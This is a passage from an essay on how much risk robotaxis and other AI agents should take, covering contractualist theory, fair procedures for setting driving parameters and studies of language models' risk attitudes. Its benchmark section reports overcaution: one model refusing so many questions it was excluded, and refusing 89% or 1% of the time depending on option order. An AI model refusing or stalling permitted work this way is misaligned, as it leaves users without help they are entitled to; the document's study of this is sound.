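| School crossing guard who never rides | Loses $78 | Six seconds |

The crossing guard meets 50 times as many robotaxis as the average resident. Cost-benefit analysis favoured five seconds because the total gain was larger than the total harm. An ex ante contractualist would side with the guard, who has the strongest individual claim. If nobody's exposure were more than about 12 times the average, the rider's claim would be the strongest and the two methods would agree. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* raises the worry that ex ante contractualism can become hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. In this case, whether they differ depends on how exposed the most exposed person is. The company could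 meet the guard's objection by using longer gaps only near schools.

Johann Frick is the best-known defender of the ex ante view. Its critics think it gives too much weight to whether we know in advance who is in danger. They can point to Hansson's example of a chemical plant with a gas leak, where the only person who can repair it would have a 90% chance of dying. The plant could instead release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The repairer's claim is 900 times stronger than any neighbour's, so on the ex ante view the plant should release the gas, even though about ten people would die. Hansson thinks a rational person might choose to protect the repairer, but a theory that requires this choice is harder to accept. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should go back to judging outcomes.

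The ex ante view also can't explain why we owe crash victims anything, according to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. If a pedestrian couldn't reasonably object to a tiny risk beforehand, it is unclear what entitles them to compensation once a car has hit them.

Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This is closer to what most of us believe, but it leaves open how much each should count. Scharding (2020) objects that any fixed limit on risk ignores people's different attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject it. Scharding proposes using the population's average attitude instead. But the most cautious people would still reject the resulting setting, and it isn't obvious why that would be unreasonable.

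### A political question

These theories are meant to identify the right answer. Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that this is the wrong goal, because people will keep disagreeing about such questions and still have to share the roads. Moral philosophy is about how an individual should act, while political philosophy is about how people can live together despite disagreement. On his view, programming a fleet is a political problem and calls for something like a compromise.

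Himmelreich discusses everyday situations, such as approaching a crosswalk when the view is blocked. A human driver slows down by feel, but engineers have to specify how the car does it. Their choice affects safety and delay, and harder acceleration and braking also affect noise and emissions. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich writes that such questions "require a city or society to agree on answers".

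But even if the question is political, we still have to choose which political process to use. A city council, a national regulator and a referendum could each produce a different gap, and each result could be presented as the public's choice. A compromise can also be unfair, especially to people who had no part in making it.

### Fair procedure in health care

Health services have faced a similar problem for decades. They can't pay for every treatment, and people disagree about who should come first. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed an approach called accountability for reasonableness. Its premise, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. The process has to meet four conditions:

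1. Publicity: anyone can find out what the decision was and the reasons for it.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, meaning people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
3. Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

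Several national and regional health bodies have adopted the framework since the late 1990s. It influenced how Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) brought social values into its advice on treatments, according to *Priority Setting in Health Care*. Researchers have also used it to assess health services, including a Ugandan hospital, in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, and Ontario's programme to reduce waiting times, which only partly met the relevance condition because it hadn't involved the public.

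We know less about whether the process leads to better decisions. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations, 12 of which used the framework. Eleven of the 16 looked only at procedure, such as whether a hospital had published its reasons, and didn't check whether patients did better.

*The ethical canary* makes the more basic criticism that people disagree about procedures as well as principles, and that the framework doesn't settle which reasons are relevant. Waymo's Chris Ludwick said that assertive driving was necessary for the company to expand in San Francisco. A fair-minded pedestrian might dismiss that as a commercial reason, while another fair-minded person who believes that each new robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver would call it a safety reason.

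The right of appeal is also weaker in driving than in medicine. A patient who is refused a drug knows about it and has a strong reason to complain, but a pedestrian whose risk of death rises by 1 in 10 million a year will never notice. Groups such as a cycling charity or a road workers' union would therefore have to be able to appeal, as well as people a car has already hurt.

### Three ways to decide

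We can use the four conditions to compare letting a company decide alone, having a regulator set a general standard, and adopting a public standard with published driving parameters and some local choice.

| | Company alone | General standard | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Crash totals, but few settings | The standard, but few settings | The main settings and the reasons for them |
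| Relevance | The company decides what counts | Public reasons for the minimum | Public reasons for each setting |
| Appeal | Riders can leave, others can only complain | People can contest the standard | People can contest a setting |
| Enforcement | The company checks itself | Permits, recalls and bans | The same, plus checks against the published numbers |

A company deciding alone can act quickly and knows the most about its software. It could meet much of the test voluntarily by publishing its reasons and letting an outside panel hear appeals. Waymo explained its 2025 change in driving style to journalists, but only after people had noticed it, and it did not give them the data behind its safety claim.

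A company also has incentives it might prefer not to publish. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants lose. Himmelreich notes that this rewards a company for driving more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

A general standard, such as Britain's draft principles, does much better because officials published the draft with their reasons and asked for comments. Still, Georgetown Law (2026) argues that regulators need transparency, care and respect for the public, and oversight to be legitimate, so being a public body isn't enough. The standard's main weakness here is that nobody has to ask whether a car should wait five seconds or six. If nobody does, there are no public reasons to examine and no decision to appeal.

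Under the third arrangement, a regulator would list perhaps a dozen parameters, such as the minimum gap for a turn and the clearance for passing a cyclist, and set a permitted range for each. Companies would estimate the crashes and delays at each value. This division of work fits Hansson's view, in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), that experts should investigate facts and options and leave the decision to others. A city could then choose values within the range, such as a minimum turning gap of seven seconds near schools and five elsewhere. Companies would publish how their cars had actually driven.

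Speed limits already work partly this way. A speed limit is a published number that varies by street, and residents can campaign to change it and the police can enforce it. The Dutch vehicle authority also approved a specific number when it let Tesla reduce its margin over the speed limit. The full arrangement would extend the same treatment to driving decisions that road signs have never covered, and it would cost more to run. It could also delay a safety improvement while a city held hearings, so a company would need permission to make urgent changes first and justify them afterwards.

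### Would published numbers work?

People might exploit published margins. If a company announces how far away a pedestrian has to be for its cars to stop, some people will step out at exactly that distance. But secrecy offers limited protection, because people learn from watching the cars, as the Austin driver who cuts off Waymos did. Some numbers are much easier to exploit than others. Knowing that a robotaxi waits for a six-second gap is almost no use to an oncoming driver, who already has priority. A regulator could publish gaps and clearances in full and keep the exact triggers for yielding in a confidential file that independent auditors can read. The public would then know less about the settings that pedestrians care about most.

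A learned driving policy may contain no number to publish. Himmelreich notes that the reasons behind such a system's choices are often hard to explain, and Douglas and colleagues add that its developers can't fully predict what it will do. The developers can still restrict its behavior, for example by preventing it from ignoring traffic signs.

An auditor can also measure the driving without understanding the software. If 3,000 randomly chosen turns include none with a gap under six seconds, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 turns break the rule. A fleet making a million turns a week makes 3,000 in about half an hour, but checking the crash rate for six-second gaps took thirty weeks.

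Measurement could also reveal unfairness. Himmelreich cites research showing that human drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's age, race and income, and software that imitates them may do the same. But companies will concentrate on whatever the auditor measures. A car could respect the six-second gap and make up the time by accelerating hard into the side street, where somebody may be crossing, so the list of parameters would have to cover the whole manoeuvre.

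Local variation could make the cars harder to predict. Someone who walks across a city boundary shouldn't have to remember a different rule for robotaxis, which is a good reason to keep some behaviour the same everywhere, above all whether a car stops for a person at a crossing. Predictability is a weaker reason to standardise gaps and clearances, because nobody relies on a robotaxi waiting for exactly six seconds. Human drivers' willingness to yield already varies from place to place, with no signs marking the change. But variation would make safety research harder, because each setting would have fewer miles from which to estimate its crash rate.

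The hardest problem is that a majority may vote to impose risk on a minority. If 70% of a city's voters mostly travel by car and 30% mostly walk, a vote on the gap will probably go the drivers' way. Pedestrians would then depend on the drivers' goodwill instead of the company's. Voters who dislike robotaxis could also demand so much caution that the service becomes useless to blind people, who can't drive themselves.

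Limits on what the majority may choose would help. The regulator's range would rule out the most dangerous settings, and Britain's draft principle against disproportionate risk to any group could apply to each city's choice. A stricter check, based on ex ante contractualism, would require the city to justify its setting to the most exposed person, such as the crossing guard. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving people at risk a role in the decision and a way to contest it, which matters most to those who would lose a vote.

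All of these protections move some power from voters to a regulator, a court or an appeal panel, whose members may have their own views about risk. They are still worth having, partly because many of the people at risk can't vote, such as children who walk to school past the cars and commuters from the next town who cycle among them. An appeal panel could hear from both groups.

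## How far do these answers apply to other AI agents that serve many people?

Many AI agents work on a computer instead of on the road. Someone might ask one to fix a program, answer emails or book a holiday, then leave it to work through the steps. Most of these agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots, and one model can serve millions of people. Its tendency to go ahead or stop in a given situation therefore affects all of those users, as well as third parties such as a colleague whose files the agent tidies up or a stranger who receives its email.

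An AI agent can treat its users differently far more easily than a robotaxi can, because one person's booking doesn't have to affect another's, while robotaxis share the street with other people. The case for individual risk settings is therefore stronger for these agents, at least when nobody else bears the risk.

### Proxy or standard tool

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk an agent should have in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. They wrote the report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI. In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one because she can reserve a table there. An agent that knew only their tastes and the odds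 couldn't choose correctly for both of them.

One solution is a proxy agent, which represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as a good personal assistant would. The other is a standard tool, whose developer sets or limits its attitude to risk. People choose such a tool for its results, much as they choose a pension fund.

The choice between a standard tool and a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client is cautious only to make sure they have enough money, they have lost nothing. If they also mind having their savings gambled, the adviser has still deprived them of something. The first reason for caution favours a standard tool, and the second favours a proxy.

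Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, from least to most control by the developer:

1. Copy the user's attitude completely.
2. Copy it unless it is unreasonable.
3. Start from a default and adjust it partly to the user.
4. Use the attitude that is common in the user's demographic group.
5. Offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
6. Fix a different attitude for each kind of task.
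7. Fix one attitude for everything.

Tesla's driving profiles resemble the menu, and a robotaxi fleet with no rider settings resembles the last arrangement. *Agentic Enterprise* (2025) argues for something like the menu, so that people comfortable with high risks can pick more exploratory agents and others can pick safer ones. That works well if users bear the results themselves. But when developers write the menu, risks to other people may not be their first concern. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues studied 35 developers of agent products and found that they put product and business risks first.

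### Finding out what a user wants

A proxy has to learn its user's attitude to risk. It could watch what the user does, follow instructions such as "be careful", or ask the user to choose between options. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the last method with a travel agent that offers two itineraries. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The other has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who clearly prefers the first is probably risk averse about travel time.

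Clatterbuck and colleagues don't recommend relying on such questions, because people tend to be more cautious when real money is at stake than they predict, and which of two people appears more cautious can depend on how they are asked. They would rather ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then match each person to one of a few preset classes. In their airport example, someone who answers 0 or 1 arrives six hours before an international flight, while someone who answers 9 or 10 arrives one hour before. In a summary of the work, they suggest that such classes may work better than learning each user's attitude in detail.

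That seems sensible, but a single answer can't cover every task. In one study they cite, people's willingness to take risks in one area, such as driving, health or money, had a correlation of about 0.5 with their willingness in another, so a bold driver may still be a cautious investor. Self-reports can also be wrong, like those of the students who misjudged their own driving style in the simulator.

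### What developers owe

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for what their agents do, because developers design and supervise them. Companies that deploy the agents can be responsible too. For example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised.

Developers owe users thorough testing and an honest report of how their agents have performed. For an AI travel agent, this report could include the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Developers should also refuse to offer some settings, such as one that makes a financial agent put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets.

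Under Lara Buchak's rule, an agent that doesn't know a user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule accounts for losses but not for missed gains. An overcautious investment agent deprives its user of money too, and the user may have good reason to complain.

Developers also have duties to people who never use the agent, and those duties can override a user's preference. For example, these people could be harmed if many agents were bolder than most people. The agents could drive up prices, and cautious people might have to take more risk to compete. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to fast traffic in Chicago, where cautious drivers may have to speed to keep up.

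### The attitudes that models already have

An AI model has some attitude to risk even if nobody chose one for it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Clatterbuck co-wrote, measured this attitude in nine models. In the basic task, a model chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The researchers varied the guaranteed amount to find where the model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. A switch at about 9.5 tokens counts as risk neutral, and a lower number means more caution.

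OpenAI's main models have moved towards risk neutrality, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. But some models from other companies were more cautious when the tokens were for a person:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

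Larger sums also made some models more cautious. Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. A company that tested an agent only with small sums would misjudge how it handles large ones.

The researchers then put the gambles into 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop or investing teachers' pensions. In most scenarios, most models stayed close to risk neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. One of its replies about the pensions included an objection to taking the risk for "beneficiaries who did not consent to it". Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal what caused the choice.

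Newer models often compared only the averages. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Comparing only the averages makes a model predictable, but it would be a problem in an agent whose instructions include the user's gain and omit someone else's loss.

Extreme caution can also be inconsistent. Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first.

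These tests used only even odds, so they can't show how a model treats a one-in-a-million disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does in a real task.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real work. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. The researchers compared how dangerous each participant thought a situation was with how boldly they then acted. Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. One exception in six is a high rate if a single test is meant to predict an agent's behaviour.

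The models' attitudes also varied less than people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found something similar among 100 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, whose risk preferences had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for people. If a million people let one such model decide for them and don't adjust it, their choices will vary much less than if they had each decided for themselves, as happens with driving when a fleet replaces human drivers.

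### Can instructions change them?

Instructions have a large effect on how much risk a language model will tolerate. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three older models an investment firm's questionnaire, on which a higher score means more tolerance for risk. GPT-4o averaged 11 when told to answer as a risk-averse person, 22 as a risk-neutral one and 39 as a risk-seeking one. It also adjusted to details such as age when told nothing about risk, scoring 30 as an investor in their 20s and 20 as one in their 50s. Those scores may be fair averages for each age group, but an agent that relied on them would be too cautious for a 55-year-old who is comfortable with risk.

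Prompts change some models' risk tolerance more than others'. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested cautious and aggressive prompts on six small models. One version of Qwen2.5 moved from 16 to 45 on a standard questionnaire, while a version specialised in mathematics moved only from 25 to 33.

Telling an agent to take more risk can also change its behavior more than intended. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally switched to a gamble when its reward reached about 125 tokens, but they switched at only 20 when told to be risk-taking. Adjusting the model's internal activity directly gave smoother control.

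A user who asks for a bolder agent may get one that makes worse decisions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whether or not you like risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that a risk-seeking instruction still made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid far too much, and that risk-averse instructions made models bid too little.

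Wang and colleagues found that training models to follow a chosen attitude to risk was more stable than prompting them. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training could make models with 9 to 31 billion parameters risk averse even in situations unlike those they had trained on. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose caution can be set each time someone uses it, which would suit a setting that users control. These methods make a proxy easier to build, but developers would still have to find out what the user's attitude to risk really is, which is the problem Clatterbuck and colleagues emphasise.

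### What developers tell their agents to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should avoid mistakes about what the user wants by considering which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and asking when appropriate. It should limit mistakes in carrying out the task by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within its bounds. The rules also cover harm to people other than the user, since one of the examples is sharing false and damaging information about a person. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

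Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should be especially cautious about destructive actions, because pausing for a person's approval is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. In weighing a harm, the models should also consider whether it can be reversed and whether it falls only on people who consented to the risk.

These rules leave a lot to the model's judgement. The model has to turn "carefully" into a decision to act or wait, as with the "safe gap" in the Highway Code, and the user may never learn what threshold it used.

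### A non-refundable ticket

Suppose an agent is booking a $300 flight for a user who has a 10% chance of having to cancel. The fare is non-refundable unless the user pays an extra $45, which the airline keeps either way. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The expected loss from cancelling is $30, so a risk-neutral user wouldn't pay the $45. Someone who follows Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² would, because they would pay up to $57 to avoid the risk.

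Both choices are reasonable, and the user bears the loss. A million such users would save $15 million in total if none of them paid for the refund option, but that's a weak reason for the developer to overrule the cautious ones, because their choice costs nobody else anything. How often the same user flies matters more. Someone who makes 50 such bookings a year has only about a 12% chance of losing more in cancelled fares than the refund option would have cost, so they would have good reason to skip it.

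Some rules should still apply to every user. An agent that reads 4/5 as 4 May when the user meant 5 April could make the same mistake in thousands of bookings. The agent could show the user the date and price before it pays. If a wrong booking loses $300 and there is a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood, checking saves $6 on average. Checking takes about twenty seconds of the user's time, which costs 11 cents at $20 an hour, so it would be worthwhile even if the agent made this mistake only once in 2,700 bookings.

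### A shared database

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate records from a database that the user shares with 199 other people. There is a 1-in-500 chance that the agent will delete something they need, in which case all 200 people will lose three hours each. Making a backup first would prevent the loss but take ten minutes.

If the agent skips the backup, the user loses 22 seconds on average and the whole group loses 72 minutes. Even a risk-neutral user who counted only their own time would skip it, because making the backup takes longer than 22 seconds. The agent shouldn't let them, for the same reason that a rider shouldn't be able to shorten the gap a robotaxi accepts in oncoming traffic. The user could still ask for more caution, such as a trial run on a copy.

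The database has an owner, usually the employer, who can require backups and decide who may delete records. That makes it easier to set a common limit than on a public road. But the owner may not speak for everyone whose records are in the database. A hospital in a hurry, for example, could accept a risk that its patients would reject, so the developer or a regulator should set minimum safeguards that the owner can't remove.

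Waiting can harm other people too. If the duplicates are causing customers to be billed twice, an agent that waits until Monday for approval lets the double billing continue until then.

Many tasks combine features of both cases. An email that an agent sends in the user's name can embarrass the user and harm the person it describes. The user could choose the email's tone and how often to review drafts, but shouldn't be able to switch off checks on damaging claims about other people.

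### How agents differ from cars

Risk is harder to measure for other AI agents than for robotaxis. Fleet operators can count crashes per mile, but no similar unit covers both booking a flight and deleting a record. Harm from an agent may also appear weeks later, or affect someone who never learns that an agent caused it. Developers could measure one kind of task at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,500 deletions without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 500. A popular agent might make 1,500 deletions in minutes, but someone would have to check them.

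There is also no licensed human to compare an agent with. Britain can hold robotaxis to the standard of a careful and competent driver because it already tests human drivers, but nobody needs a licence to book travel or tidy a database. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules for professionals such as lawyers and financial advisers. Those rules cover duties to clients in detail, so they would probably help more with booking travel than with tidying a database.

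Other agents have a large advantage over robotaxis because they can often pause. A robotaxi that stops to ask a question blocks the street, and it can't ask the pedestrian. An agent can usually wait without getting in anyone's way, and it can sometimes ask the person who would bear the risk, such as the database's owner. It can also make some actions reversible, as with the backup, while nobody can undo a collision.

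Asking a user for approval only helps if they have time to think and are still paying attention. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its safety driver had completed the route more than 70 times, and the car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver. An agent that asks for approval fifty times a day could put its user in a similar position, formally responsible for actions they approved without reading the requests. Developers would do better to have the agent ask only about actions that it can't undo or that could hurt somebody else, and to have it ask early enough for the answer to change what happens.
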